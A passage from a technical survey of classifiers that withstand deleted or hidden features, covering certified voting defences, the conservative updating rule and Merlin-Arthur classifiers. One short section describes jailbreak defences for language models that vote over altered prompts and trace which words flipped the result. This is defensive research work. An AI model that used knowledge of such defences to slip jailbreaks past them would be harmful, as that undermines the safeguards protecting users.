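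The digit results also depended on how the researchers set the adversary's budget. When deleting any MNIST pixel used the same amount of the budget, even a small budget let the adversary defeat all the classifiers. The reported gains come from tests in which deleting an informative pixel used more of the budget, so the adversary could delete fewer of them. Dekel and colleagues justify this by suggesting that a designer could use more reliable sensors for the important pixels. That is reasonable for hardware faults, but an adversary who can cover any part of an image can cover the informative parts just as easily.

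van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, object that worst-case deletion is rare in practice and that training against it is slow and complicated. They train against random deletion instead, minimising the average loss over every possible deletion. For some losses they can calculate this average exactly, without generating any damaged examples. This suits sensors that fail by chance, but it offers less protection against an adversary. In the five-feature example, deleting one feature at random defeats the weights 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 only one time in five, whereas an adversary would succeed every time.

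### Voting over parts of the input

Both training methods work only with linear classifiers and assume that lost features become zero, whereas voting works with any classifier and makes no assumption about the values an adversary substitutes.

*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version in which 900 features are split into nine groups of 100 and a separate classifier votes on each group. One altered feature can affect only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the right class to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by two. If the vote is 7 to 2, two altered features can cut the lead from five to one, so the right class still wins, but three can reverse the result.

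Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use random subsets instead of fixed groups. A single network classifies many partial views of an image, each showing k randomly chosen pixels, and the most common answer wins. Hidden pixels have a special code that differs from every colour, and the network trains on views of this kind. The adversary may change any ρ pixels of the full image. A view that contains none of the changed pixels is the same as before, so its vote cannot change. The largest share of votes that the adversary can affect is therefore the share of views containing at least one changed pixel:

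Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

Here d is the number of pixels, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them.

For MNIST, d is 784 and the best results came with k = 45. If the adversary changes eight pixels, Δ is 37.8 percent. Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of all possible views of an image "7". The attack can reduce this share to 52.2 percent at worst, which is still a majority, so no change to eight pixels can alter the answer. Such a guarantee is called a certificate, and it holds against every attack within the limit, known or unknown. With nine changed pixels, Δ is 41.4 percent and the guarantee fails, because the share could drop to 48.6 percent.

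There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, so the system samples 10,000 views, and the certificate holds with 95 percent confidence. If the sampled vote is too close to call, the system abstains. The table gives the results that Levine and Feizi reported for one setting on each dataset. The last column shows how many pixels can be changed with at least half of the test images still certified to be classified correctly.

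| Dataset | Pixels per view | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Accuracy, voting (%) | Abstentions (%) | Median certificate (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 0.45 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0 | 78.3 | 0.93 | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2 | 61.0 | 0.00 | 16 |

Showing more pixels per view makes each vote more accurate but gives the adversary influence over more votes. On MNIST, raising k from 45 to 100 increased accuracy to 98.8 percent but halved the median certificate, to four pixels. The certificates may understate the protection. The attack that Levine and Feizi tried on MNIST had to change a median of 31 pixels, even though they counted forcing an abstention as a success.

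### Letting individual voters abstain

The guarantee improves when the adversary's changes must lie close together, as with a sticker on a road sign. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, considered an adversary who may rewrite every pixel in a 5-by-5 square anywhere in the image. Their best version takes each vote from a narrow vertical band of the image, with one band starting at each column. An MNIST image has only 28 bands, so the system can count every vote without sampling. If the bands are two pixels wide, the square can touch at most six of them and reduce a lead by at most 12, so a lead of 13 is always safe.

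In this version, a band votes for a class only if the network's score for that class is above a threshold, so it may abstain or vote for more than one class. Suppose that 17 bands of a digit vote "7", three vote "1", and the other eight are completely black. If the black bands abstain, the lead is 14 and the answer is certified. If they must vote, they all vote for the same class because the network receives identical input from each. If that class is "1", the lead shrinks to six and the answer is no longer certified.

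On MNIST, the threshold raised certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified, from 22.2 to 53.2 percent. These figures use the best band width for each method. Accuracy on unattacked images also rose slightly, from 95.4 to 96.8 percent. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose only from 57.4 to 58.1 percent. Levine and Feizi suggest that the threshold helped less there because a band of a photograph always contains some information, while a band of a digit is often blank.

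The system assigns a class to every image, but the same theorem could also be used to decide when to abstain. If one class leads by at least 13 on the received image, no 5-by-5 patch can have changed the answer. A predictor that answered only in those cases could be wrong under attack only on images that the system already misclassified without one. On the MNIST figures, its robust error would be at most 3.2 percent, compared with a guaranteed bound of 46.8 percent without abstention. However, it would also abstain on many unattacked images, and this natural abstention rate could be as high as 46.8 percent. Levine and Feizi did not test this rule.

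### Tracing a vote back to its features

Researchers now also use voting over feature subsets to protect language models. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) describes defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These defences make many altered copies of a prompt, label the model's response to each as harmful or harmless, and combine the labels to decide whether to accept the prompt.

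Wang and Jia add a way to find which words decided the result. They score each word based on how often the views containing it voted for the winning class. If an adversary flips the answer by changing a few words, the method guarantees, under certain conditions, that the highest-scoring words include some of the changed ones. Scoring adds only about 0.03 seconds because it reuses votes the system has already collected. Standard methods would have to repeat the whole vote many times, which can take more than a million runs of the underlying model. The scores can help someone investigate an attack afterwards, but they do not increase the number of changes the vote can withstand.

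### A known limit and enough redundancy

All of these defences need a limit on what the adversary can do. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, notes that without one, the adversary can remove all information from the data. The designer must also know roughly what the limit is. A certificate for eight pixels gives no assurance against nine, and planning for a much larger attack than necessary lowers accuracy or shrinks the set of inputs the classifier can handle.

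The other requirement is redundancy, since the features that survive must still identify the class. For voting, most of the small groups must be informative enough to give the right answer. Mesterharm and colleagues found enough redundancy when recognising italic letters from 409 features. With 25 voters, the error rate was about 6 percent without an attack and at most about 10 percent with five altered features. On census records with 68 features, accuracy fell quickly as they added voters, so they used only three. On forest data with 54 features, voting helped against one or two altered features. With three or more, every method they tested did worse than always predicting the most common type of forest.

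Some tasks have no redundancy. Mesterharm and colleagues give the example of a class that depends on three particular features out of 1,000 all being present. A random group of features must contain more than 793 of them to have an even chance of including all three. Even a classifier that sees all the features would fail if the adversary could alter one of the three, because that change makes a member of the class look like a non-member.

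## Classifying a record when nobody knows why parts are missing

The training and voting defences need a limit on how many features the adversary can remove, and often nobody can state one. A patient's record may have blank entries because a machine broke, a doctor was in a hurry or the patient had something to conceal. The adversary in this section may hide any number of features, but the visible values are true and the classifier can tell which features are missing. A classifier that may abstain can withstand this adversary without making extra errors, but it may answer very rarely.

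### Averaging over the hidden values

Classifiers that work with probabilities usually deal with a gap by averaging. For each completion, they find the probability of each class, and they weight it by how common that completion is among records with the same visible values. If x_S is the partial view and r is one way of filling in the hidden features, the probability of class c is

p(c | x_S) = Σ p(r | x_S) · p(c | x_S, r)

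where the sum runs over all values of r. As with Chow's rule and the half-covered digits, the result holds for records in general but may be wrong for those with this particular gap.

As de Cooman and Zaffalon explain in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, averaging over the possible completions is safe under coarsening at random, which means that every complete record that could have produced the incomplete one was equally likely to produce it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given completion is the true one is proportional to how common it is times how often it produces this gap. If the second factor is the same for all completions, it cancels out, and each completion is weighted only by how common it is.

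They illustrate the problem with a disease that affects 1 percent of people and a test that is never wrong. If a patient's result is missing, averaging over the possible results gives a 99 percent probability that the patient is healthy. But if only positive results go missing, every patient with a missing result is ill, and if only negative results go missing, every such patient is healthy. Other processes can produce any probability in between, and the record does not show which one applied.

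### The Monty Hall puzzle

The Monty Hall puzzle shows how averaging fails when someone chooses what to reveal. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, say door 2, and lets the contestant switch to door 3. Averaging uses only the fact that the car is not behind door 2, so it gives doors 1 and 3 a probability of one half each.

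This ignores how Monty came to open door 2. If the car is behind door 3, he had no alternative. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and he opens door 2 with some probability q. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is therefore

(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

This equals one half only if q is 1, while the same calculation for the case where Monty opens door 3 gives one half only if q is 0. Averaging therefore can't be right in both cases, whatever Monty's habit is. The familiar solution, which gives door 3 a probability of two thirds, assumes that he tosses a fair coin when he has a choice.

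Since the puzzle gives no information about Monty's habits, de Cooman and Zaffalon allow every value of q. The probability that the car is behind door 1 can then be anywhere from 0 to one half. Switching is never worse than staying but may be no better, so they do not quite recommend it, though a contestant should accept any payment to switch, however small.

Even the advice to switch fails if Monty may decline to open a door. Switching always loses if he opens one only when the contestant has picked the car, and always wins if he opens one only when the contestant has picked a goat. The probability that the car is behind door 1 can now be anywhere from 0 to 1. Monty has the same power as an adversary who sees a complete record and decides which parts to show.

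### Modelling the reason for the gap

If we knew how the gaps arise, we could add that process to the model and get a single probability. De Cooman and Zaffalon doubt this is practical. In medicine, for example, patients tend to report symptoms that are present and urgent, and doctors tend to ask about them. Describing these habits can take as much work as describing the diseases, and a description that fits one hospital may not fit another.

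Learning how values go missing from past records is also risky. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) gives an example in which each record has two features, A and B, each either 0 or 1. A record belongs to class 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and to class 0 otherwise. At first, B goes missing only when A is 1 and B is 0, so every record with A = 1 and B missing is in class 1. A classifier that learns this pattern will get all such records right in testing, because the test records come from the same source.

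Once the classifier is in use, B starts to go missing only when both features are 1. Records missing B look the same as before but now belong to class 0, and accuracy on them falls to 0 percent. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the test results. The change here is accidental, but an adversary could cause it deliberately.

### The conservative updating rule

The alternative that de Cooman and Zaffalon propose is to allow for every possible explanation of the gap. Their conservative updating rule fills in the hidden features in every possible way and computes the class probabilities for each completion separately. The lowest and highest values give a range for each class:

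from min p(c | x_S, r) to max p(c | x_S, r), over all completions r

The rule discards a class if some other class is more probable under every completion of the record. If one class is left, the predictor outputs it. If several are left, the predictor does not choose between them, which counts here as an abstention. The list of remaining classes may still be useful, for instance to a doctor who can now rule out some diseases.

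When nobody knows why features are missing, the probability of a class can lie anywhere between its lowest and highest values across the possible completions of the record. Whatever process hid the features, the probability given the gap is a weighted average of the probabilities under the completions, so it cannot fall outside this range. It can reach either end, because a process that hides these features only for one completion gives that completion all the weight.

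Comparing class probabilities separately for each completion, meaning each way of filling in the missing values, settles more cases than comparing their ranges. For example, one class might have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.35 under two completions, and another 0.4 and 0.3. The ranges overlap, but the first class is more probable under both completions, so the rule discards the second.

For a fuller example, take a clinic that diagnoses an illness from two features, a test result and whether the patient has a fever. The probabilities of illness are:

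| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Test negative | 0.4 | 0.05 |

A patient has a fever, but the test result is missing. In this clinic, 70 percent of feverish patients test positive, so averaging over the two possible results gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and the answer "ill". If the missing result was negative, the complete record would have given 0.4 and the answer "healthy", so hiding a negative result changes the answer.

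The conservative rule gives a range of 0.4 to 0.9. Since "ill" is more probable under one completion and "healthy" under the other, the predictor abstains. If only the fever entry is missing, the range after a positive test is 0.7 to 0.9, and the predictor answers "ill". After a negative test, the range is 0.05 to 0.4, and it answers "healthy". In this clinic, the predictor abstains exactly when the test result is missing.

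### The irrelevance assumption

The rule's one assumption about the hiding process is that, once the complete record x is known, learning which parts were hidden does not change the probability of any class. If o is the incomplete record, this means that p(c | x, o) = p(c | x). De Cooman and Zaffalon consider this the defining feature of a missing-data problem. They argue that if missingness itself helped to predict the class, the designer should add it to the model as another feature.

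Zaffalon and Miranda show that, without the assumption, a process might produce a particular gap only for ill patients, or only for healthy ones, regardless of their features. The probability range for every class would then be 0 to 1 on every incomplete record, so we could conclude nothing about the patient's class.

An adversary who knows the true class can violate the assumption. In the clinic, one in ten patients with a fever and a positive test is healthy. Suppose the adversary hides the fever entry only for these healthy patients. Every record with a positive test and a missing fever entry then belongs to a healthy patient, although the rule gives a probability of illness between 0.7 and 0.9. That range is therefore unreliable against this adversary, but the guarantee on the predictor's answers still holds because it does not depend on the assumption.

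### Why hiding can cause only abstention

Under any mask, the conservative predictor is guaranteed either to give the full-view answer or to abstain. The full-view answer is the most probable class given the complete record, which is what a forced classifier would output.

To prove this, suppose the predictor names class c on a partial view. By the rule, c is more probable than every other class under every completion. The values the adversary hid are one of those completions, so c is also the most probable class on the complete record, which makes it the full-view answer.

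The proof does not depend on why features are missing, so it holds for any number of hidden features, even if an adversary who knows the true class chose which ones to hide. It requires only that the visible values are correct and that the real record is among the completions the predictor checks.

Hiding therefore adds no errors, but the errors the classifier makes on complete records remain. Among the clinic's feverish patients, the full-view answer is wrong for 10 percent of those who test positive and 40 percent of those who test negative. Since 70 percent test positive, the answer is wrong for 7 + 12 = 19 percent of feverish patients. If an adversary may hide the test or leave it visible, the conservative predictor's robust error for these patients is still 19 percent.

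Averaging does much worse against the same adversary. It classifies feverish patients as ill when the test is hidden and as healthy when the test is visible and negative. The adversary can therefore cause an error on every feverish patient who tests negative, by hiding the test if the patient is healthy and leaving it visible if the patient is ill. The robust error rises to 7 + 30 = 37 percent.

No predictor with the same guarantee can answer more often than the conservative rule. The rule answers whenever all completions have the same full-view answer. If two completions have different full-view answers, any predictor with the guarantee has to abstain, as with the 3 and the 8 that have identical right halves.

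### When the rule stops answering

The guarantee can require a very high rate of abstention. If the clinic never runs the test, the predictor abstains on every patient, so its natural abstention rate is 100 percent, even though "ill" would be the right answer for 75 percent of feverish patients. Averaging is justified here because the result is missing whatever it would have been, so its absence carries no information. De Cooman and Zaffalon acknowledge that their rule is much too weak for a feature that is always missing, and they recommend it only when nothing is known about why values are missing.

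A more detailed model can make the problem worse, because each additional feature missing from the record adds more possible completions, which can widen the range but never narrow it.

The rule also ignores how rare a completion is. De Cooman and Zaffalon demonstrate the rule on "Asia", a standard invented example of a Bayesian network. Such a network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The question in the example is whether a patient who smokes and has an abnormal chest X-ray has lung cancer. The record does not show whether the patient has tuberculosis, bronchitis or shortness of breath.

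Averaging puts the probability of cancer at 0.646 and leads to a diagnosis of cancer. The conservative rule gives a range from 0.1 to just over 0.93, so the predictor abstains. The low end comes from completions in which the patient has tuberculosis, which would explain the X-ray and leave cancer no more likely than for any other smoker. The high end comes from completions in which the patient is short of breath but has neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis.

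By the network's figures, only about 7 percent of smokers with an abnormal X-ray have tuberculosis, but that possibility alone sets the low end of the range. If the record showed that the patient had tuberculosis, the probability of cancer would be 0.1 under every remaining completion, so the predictor would answer "no cancer".

### The work of checking every completion

A record with 30 missing yes-or-no entries has more than a billion completions, but in a Bayesian network the computer can often avoid trying them all. The only variables that matter are those linked directly to the class and any others that point to a variable the class points to. If the links among these variables form no loops, the computer can find the least favourable values for each table separately and multiply the results. The time this takes is proportional to the size of that part of the network.

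If the network has loops, the computer has to try every combination of values for enough variables to break them, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. In an earlier version of the paper, de Cooman and Zaffalon claimed that the method was fast for all networks, but they withdrew the claim as invalid. Zaffalon and Miranda cite a later proof that classifying with the rule is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every network.

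Image classifiers pose a further difficulty. When half of an MNIST digit is hidden, most ways of filling in the 392 missing pixels look nothing like handwriting, but a neural network still assigns each resulting image a class. Unless the designer could exclude these meaningless completions, the predictor would probably abstain almost every time because it would find one that changed the answer.

An approach that takes less computation is to estimate in advance which features matter for which classes. Sadhukhan, Palit and Sengupta (2022), in *Reconnoitering the class distinguishing abilities of the features, to know them better*, train one classifier on all the features and, for each feature, another without it. They then measure how well each classifier separates every pair of classes. The system abstains if a missing feature is important for telling the two most likely classes apart. For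 example, when choosing between a 1 and a 7, it would abstain if the top right quarter of the image were missing, but not if the bottom left quarter were.

On five datasets, the system's predictions were much more accurate on records it answered than on records it refused. But its scores come from counts of mistakes over many records, so they can't guarantee anything about a particular record, and an adversary could look for records where the scores are misleading.

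### Being cautious about some features only

The conservative updating rule treats every gap with the same suspicion, even if some have a harmless explanation. Zaffalon and Miranda answer this objection with their conservative inference rule, which divides the features into two groups. In one group, values go missing at random in the sense that averaging requires. In the other, nobody knows why they go missing. The rule averages over hidden features in the first group and checks every completion of those in the second. If u stands for a completion of the second group, the lowest probability of class c is

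min p(c | x_S, u), over all completions u

where each probability already includes the averaging over the first group. The clinic that never runs the test can put it in the first group, get 0.75 for feverish patients and answer "ill". A clinic where someone may be removing results should put the test in the second group, and its predictor will abstain when the result is missing.

Zaffalon and Miranda show how this works with another patient in the Asia network, who is short of breath but has no sign of bronchitis. A junior doctor has asked about smoking and recent travel to Asia, but has established only that exactly one of the two applies. He ran no tests. A senior doctor suspects that the patient is concealing something, so she puts smoking and travel in the second group. The tests go in the first, because the junior doctor's failure to run them had nothing to do with their results. That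 leaves two completions to check:

| | Probability of cancer | Probability of tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Visited Asia, does not smoke | 0.052 | 0.258 |
| Smokes, has not visited Asia | 0.423 | 0.042 |
| Average of the two, weighted by frequency | 0.418 | 0.045 |

The average points clearly to cancer, because visits to Asia are rare in this network. The doctor might also conclude from it that asking the patient again would waste time. An abnormal X-ray would then raise the probability of cancer to 0.859.

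The conservative inference rule doesn't determine whether the patient has cancer or tuberculosis, so the doctor asks for more information and learns that the patient has visited Asia and doesn't smoke. Given these facts and an abnormal X-ray, the probability of tuberculosis is 0.754 and the probability of cancer is 0.151. Averaging would have led to the wrong diagnosis, and the X-ray would have made the doctor more confident in it.

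This example also depends on the newer rule's ability to use partial information to eliminate completions. The older rule recognises only values that are fully known or entirely missing, so it could not use the fact that exactly one of the two answers was yes. The newer rule also skips combinations that are impossible under the model. It appears to be harder to compute than the older rule, although Zaffalon and Miranda point to approximate methods that can handle large networks.

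The same approach applies to gaps in the training data. Zaffalon and Miranda trained two classifiers on ten records to predict whether a person smokes from whether they have cancer and bronchitis. The standard naive Bayes classifier ignores missing values, while the other considers every way of filling them in. When trained on complete records, naive Bayes classified a person with bronchitis and a missing cancer entry as a smoker.

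They then deleted selected bronchitis entries from the training records so that the remaining ones suggested the opposite pattern. Naive Bayes now predicted, with a probability of 0.90, that the same person was not a smoker. The cautious classifier abstained, whereas a confidence threshold of 0.85 would have accepted the reversed prediction.

Dividing the features into two groups also narrows the guarantee to the second group. By the same proof as before, the predictor either abstains or gives the answer it would have given with every feature in that group visible. An adversary who can hide a feature in the first group can flip the answer, as hiding the negative test did.

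The designer can't use the incomplete records to check which group a feature belongs in, because a test of whether values go missing at random would have to compare the hidden values with the visible ones. The designer has to decide from knowledge of how each entry reaches the record and who could have removed it. A reading from a sensor that sometimes fails may belong in the first group, but an answer that applicants can leave blank when it would count against them belongs in the second.

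## Merlin-Arthur classifiers, trained against an opponent who selects the evidence

Checking every completion, as the conservative rule does, isn't practical for images. Wäldchen and colleagues instead use a second program to search for misleading partial views during training, and teach the classifier to abstain on the ones it finds. This adversary hides all but a few pixels or table entries, and cannot alter the visible ones. Unlike the conservative rule, the classifier doesn't give a guarantee for every record. Its error rates are measured on test data and are only as reliable as the search for misleading views.

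### A classifier, a helper and an opponent

The names come from complexity theory, where a verifier called Arthur checks evidence from a powerful prover called Merlin, who may be dishonest. In the classifier, Arthur, Merlin and a third player called Morgana are programs. During training, Merlin and Morgana receive the complete input and its true class, and each chooses at most k features to leave visible. Merlin looks for features that lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana looks for ones that lead to a wrong class. Arthur receives one partial view, with no indication of which program chose it, and outputs a class or "don't know".

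Arthur therefore has to treat a view the same way whoever sent it. If Merlin can use some features as evidence for a class, Morgana can use them too whenever they occur in an input from another class. Merlin is needed because a classifier trained against Morgana alone could avoid every error by always abstaining.

Chang and colleagues proposed an earlier version in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019). Their version used one verifier for each class, which accepted or rejected evidence for that class, and two provers. Both provers argued for the class, one using inputs that belonged to it and the other using inputs that did not. If every verifier rejects the evidence, the outcome corresponds to "don't know". In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil and colleagues merged the two provers into one that argues for a randomly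 chosen class, so with ten classes it argues for the correct one only a tenth of the time.

Chang and colleagues' theory assumed that features occur independently, which is rarely true of images or text. Anil and colleagues' theory assumed that a perfect strategy exists and that training can reach it. Wäldchen and colleagues wanted results that hold without either assumption. Their main aim was to explain classifiers' decisions, with proof that the features Merlin shows carry information about the class.

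### Boats, islands and a private code

High accuracy alone does not prove that the features Merlin shows are evidence of the class. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of photographs of boats and islands, in which sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. Suppose Merlin and Arthur train together without Morgana. Merlin can learn to show a patch of sea whenever the photograph contains a boat, and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, and is always right. The patches themselves are no evidence of either class, but Merlin's choice of patch acts as a code that tells Arthur the answer.

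A classifier that relies on such a code is easy to attack, because anyone who shows it the sky from a photograph of a boat gets the answer "island". Morgana exploits this as soon as it joins the training. Arthur then receives patches of sky from both kinds of photograph and can avoid errors on them only by answering "don't know". The same happens with patches of sea.

Arthur now also abstains when Merlin sends sea or sky, because Morgana sends identical views. The code no longer works, so Merlin has to find features that occur in only one class, such as a sail. Morgana cannot find a sail in a photograph of an island, so Arthur can safely answer "boat" when he sees a sail.

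The same thing happened when Wäldchen and colleagues trained the programs on five of the MNIST digits. Without Morgana, the error rate stayed low even when Merlin could show only a few pixels, although those pixels revealed little about the digit. With Morgana, the error rate rose when Merlin could show only a few pixels, because he and Arthur could no longer use a code to make up for weak evidence.

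### Why Morgana's loss forgives abstention

Arthur is a neural network that gives a probability to each class and one to "don't know". Let A_c be the probability of the true class and A_0 the probability of "don't know". Training uses one loss for Merlin's views and another for Morgana's:

Merlin's loss = −log A_c

Morgana's loss = −log(A_0 + A_c)

Suppose Arthur assigns a view 10 percent probability for the true class, 85 percent for "don't know" and 5 percent for a wrong class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 if the view came from Merlin and 0.05 if it came from Morgana. If Arthur moved 80 percentage points from "don't know" to the wrong class, the loss on Morgana's view would rise to 1.90.

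Morgana can often choose a view that the classes share, such as a patch of plain sea. If the loss penalised Arthur for not naming the right class there, he would only learn to guess. Merlin's loss can penalise any answer other than the right class because Merlin is free to choose the most helpful view.

Arthur's training minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − γ) × Merlin's loss + γ × Morgana's loss

Merlin tries to minimise its loss, while Morgana tries to maximise its own. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5, which penalises wrong answers on Morgana's views more heavily than failures on Merlin's. They also train Arthur on complete images between rounds.

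Morgana searches for views on which Arthur is confidently wrong, and training then teaches Arthur to answer "don't know" on them. A confidence threshold, by contrast, is set on ordinary inputs.

### Completeness and soundness

Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's view. Soundness is the share for which he either names the right class or abstains when given Morgana's view. Wäldchen and colleagues compute the corresponding error rates, ε_c and ε_s, each on the class where it is highest, so that good results on one class cannot hide bad ones on another.

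The robust error is at most ε_s if Morgana finds a misleading view whenever one exists, but it may be higher than the measured figure if Morgana misses some.

Completeness is less closely related to the natural abstention rate. The error ε_c counts both abstentions and wrong answers, and it applies only to views that Merlin chose. When Merlin is a search program, it also needs to know the true class. A completeness of 95 percent then means that someone who knows the answer can nearly always convey it to Arthur with k genuine features. It does not measure how often Arthur would answer on features that happened to be visible.

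### Features that determine the class

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative a view is by its precision. The precision of a view that Merlin picks from an input y is the probability that a random input containing the same features belongs to the same class as y. With equally common classes, a patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, and a sail has a precision of 1 if no island photograph contains one. Merlin's average precision is the mean over all inputs y.

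Their first theorem assumes the best possible Arthur and a perfect Morgana, but allows Merlin any strategy. An input counts as a failure if Arthur does not name the right class on Merlin's view, or if Morgana has a view on which Arthur names the wrong one. Let ε_M be the share of failures:

ε_M = min over Arthur, max over Morgana, of P(failure)

The theorem states that if we set aside a share ε_M of the inputs, Merlin's features determine the class completely among the rest.

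The proof reuses the shared-view argument. Suppose that after we remove all the failures, two of the remaining inputs, x and y, belong to different classes but both contain the view Merlin picked from y. Arthur names y's class on that view, because y is not a failure. But Morgana could show him the same view when the input is x, and he would then be wrong about x, which would make x a failure that we had already removed.

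### Fish, fruit and asymmetric feature correlation

A small ε_M does not guarantee a high average precision over all inputs, including the ones set aside. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with an invented dataset of 14 images. One class contains six images with a single fish each, all different, and one image with six pieces of fruit. The other class contains six images with a single piece of fruit each, and one image with all six fish.

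Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, whenever the image contains one, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, so ε_M is one seventh. Yet every fish and every piece of fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so seeing a particular one gives no information about the class, and the average precision is 0.5.

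Arthur does well because the fish are spread over six images in one class and packed into a single image in the other. Morgana can exploit all six of them, but only on that one image. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ. For a set of features F, consider only the inputs that contain at least one of them. For each feature z in F, compare how often it occurs among those inputs in the two classes:

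κ_l(z, F) = P(x contains z | x in the other class) / P(x contains z | x in class l)

Each fish occurs in one sixth of the fish images in the first class and in all the fish images in the second, so the ratio is 6. For a class l and a feature set F, the largest ratio among each input's features is averaged over the inputs of class l that contain any feature in F. κ is the largest such average over all choices of l and F, and is 6 in this dataset.

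A large κ does not weaken Arthur as a defence. Morgana can get a wrong answer on only two of the 14 images here, even though the evidence is worthless. The explanation fails, however, because a person who looked at one of Merlin's fish would mistake it for evidence of the class.

### The precision bound

The second theorem allows all three programs to be imperfect. It uses the relative success rate α, which measures Morgana's skill relative to Merlin's. The calculation for each class l includes only inputs that contain some view with which Merlin convinces Arthur of l. It divides Morgana's success rate at convincing Arthur of l on such inputs from the other class by Merlin's success rate on those from class l. α is the smaller of the two classes' ratios. If Morgana does as well as Merlin, α is 1.

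With B for the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, the theorem states that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

The fraction is easiest to understand when the classes are equally large, so that B is 1. Merlin's successful views for a class cover at least a share 1 − ε_c of that class. Morgana could use these views to fool Arthur on inputs of the other class that contain them, so if she is competent and rarely succeeds, only a small share of the other class can contain one. The ratio of this share to the share Merlin covers is at most ε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)). This bound holds for the views taken together, and multiplying it by κ allows for the possibility that individual views are much less informative. Converting the resulting odds into a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The theorem then subtracts ε_c for the inputs on which Merlin failed.

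The lower bound p on average precision also gives a lower bound on how much information Merlin's features provide about the class. When two classes are equally common, identifying the class takes one bit of information. If p is above 0.5, the features provide on average at least 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The table shows the result for ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02.

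| κ | α | Minimum average precision | Minimum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

The same measured error rates can therefore support a strong conclusion or none, depending on κ. In the fish and fruit dataset, ε_c and ε_s are both one seventh. With the correct κ of 6, the bound is 0.36, which is below the true precision of 0.5. Wrongly assuming that κ is 1 would give 0.71, which is above it. With 99 fish and 99 pieces of fruit instead of six of each, the same assumption would give 0.98, while the true precision would still be 0.5.

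Nobody knows how to measure κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the largest number of different views that one input contains. For square patches of a fixed size in an MNIST image, that limit is in the hundreds. With κ = 700, the bound in the example is almost zero. If Merlin may choose any set of pixels, the limit grows exponentially with the size of the image.

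They nevertheless assume in their experiments that κ is small, and give two reasons, neither of which proves it. First, Merlin and Arthur have to learn their strategy from training data, and an intricate set of uninformative features would probably not work on new images. The second reason is a conjecture that where κ is hard to compute, a set of features that exploits it is also hard to find.

### Tests on handwritten digits

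MNIST is simple enough that the bound can be checked directly. A small patch of pixels that Merlin picks often occurs in several other images, and the share of those images that show the same digit estimates the patch's precision. Wäldchen and colleagues compared this estimate with the bound for two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, taking κ and α to be about 1.

The bound was below the estimate for every size of view across ten training runs. The two were close with large views, but the bound fell sharply with very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to answer well on only one of the two digits. Since ε_c is the error on the worse class, the bound is then of little use. These results are consistent with a small κ for MNIST, but they cover only two pairs of digits and are weak evidence about other data.

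The tests also compared ways of building Merlin and Morgana, including an optimiser that searches for the best mask for each image and a neural network that learns to produce masks. The bound was closest to the estimate when both programs used the same method. It was too pessimistic when Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimiser, because Merlin relied on what it had learned from the training images while Morgana could run a new search on each test image.

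### Hiding a feature from an auditor

A classifier's designer can manipulate the results of many explanation methods. Wäldchen and colleagues demonstrated this by training ordinary networks to predict a person's sex from census records that included it, as a stand-in for an employer who hires only men. The training added a penalty when the entry for sex appeared important. The networks still predicted sex with about 98 percent accuracy, but six common explanation methods no longer gave the entry much weight.

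The same manipulation was then tried on a Merlin-Arthur classifier. Merlin could show one entry from each record and received a penalty β for showing "sex". "Marital status" and "relationship", which are closely linked to a person's sex, had been removed from the records.

| Soundness required | Penalty β | What Merlin did |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Showed "sex", and Arthur discriminated successfully |
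| No | 3.5 | Showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women |
| Yes | 3.5 | Showed "sex" despite the penalty |
| Yes | 10 | Hid "sex", and completeness fell to 0.45 |

In the second row, Merlin used a private code like the one for boats and islands, which was possible because every record has entries for education and working hours. Morgana could break this code by showing the education entry for a woman. When training required a soundness of at least 90 percent, the code stopped working, and Merlin had to reveal the sensitive entry or accuracy would collapse. Guessing between two equally common classes would score 0.5, but a classifier that may abstain can score lower.

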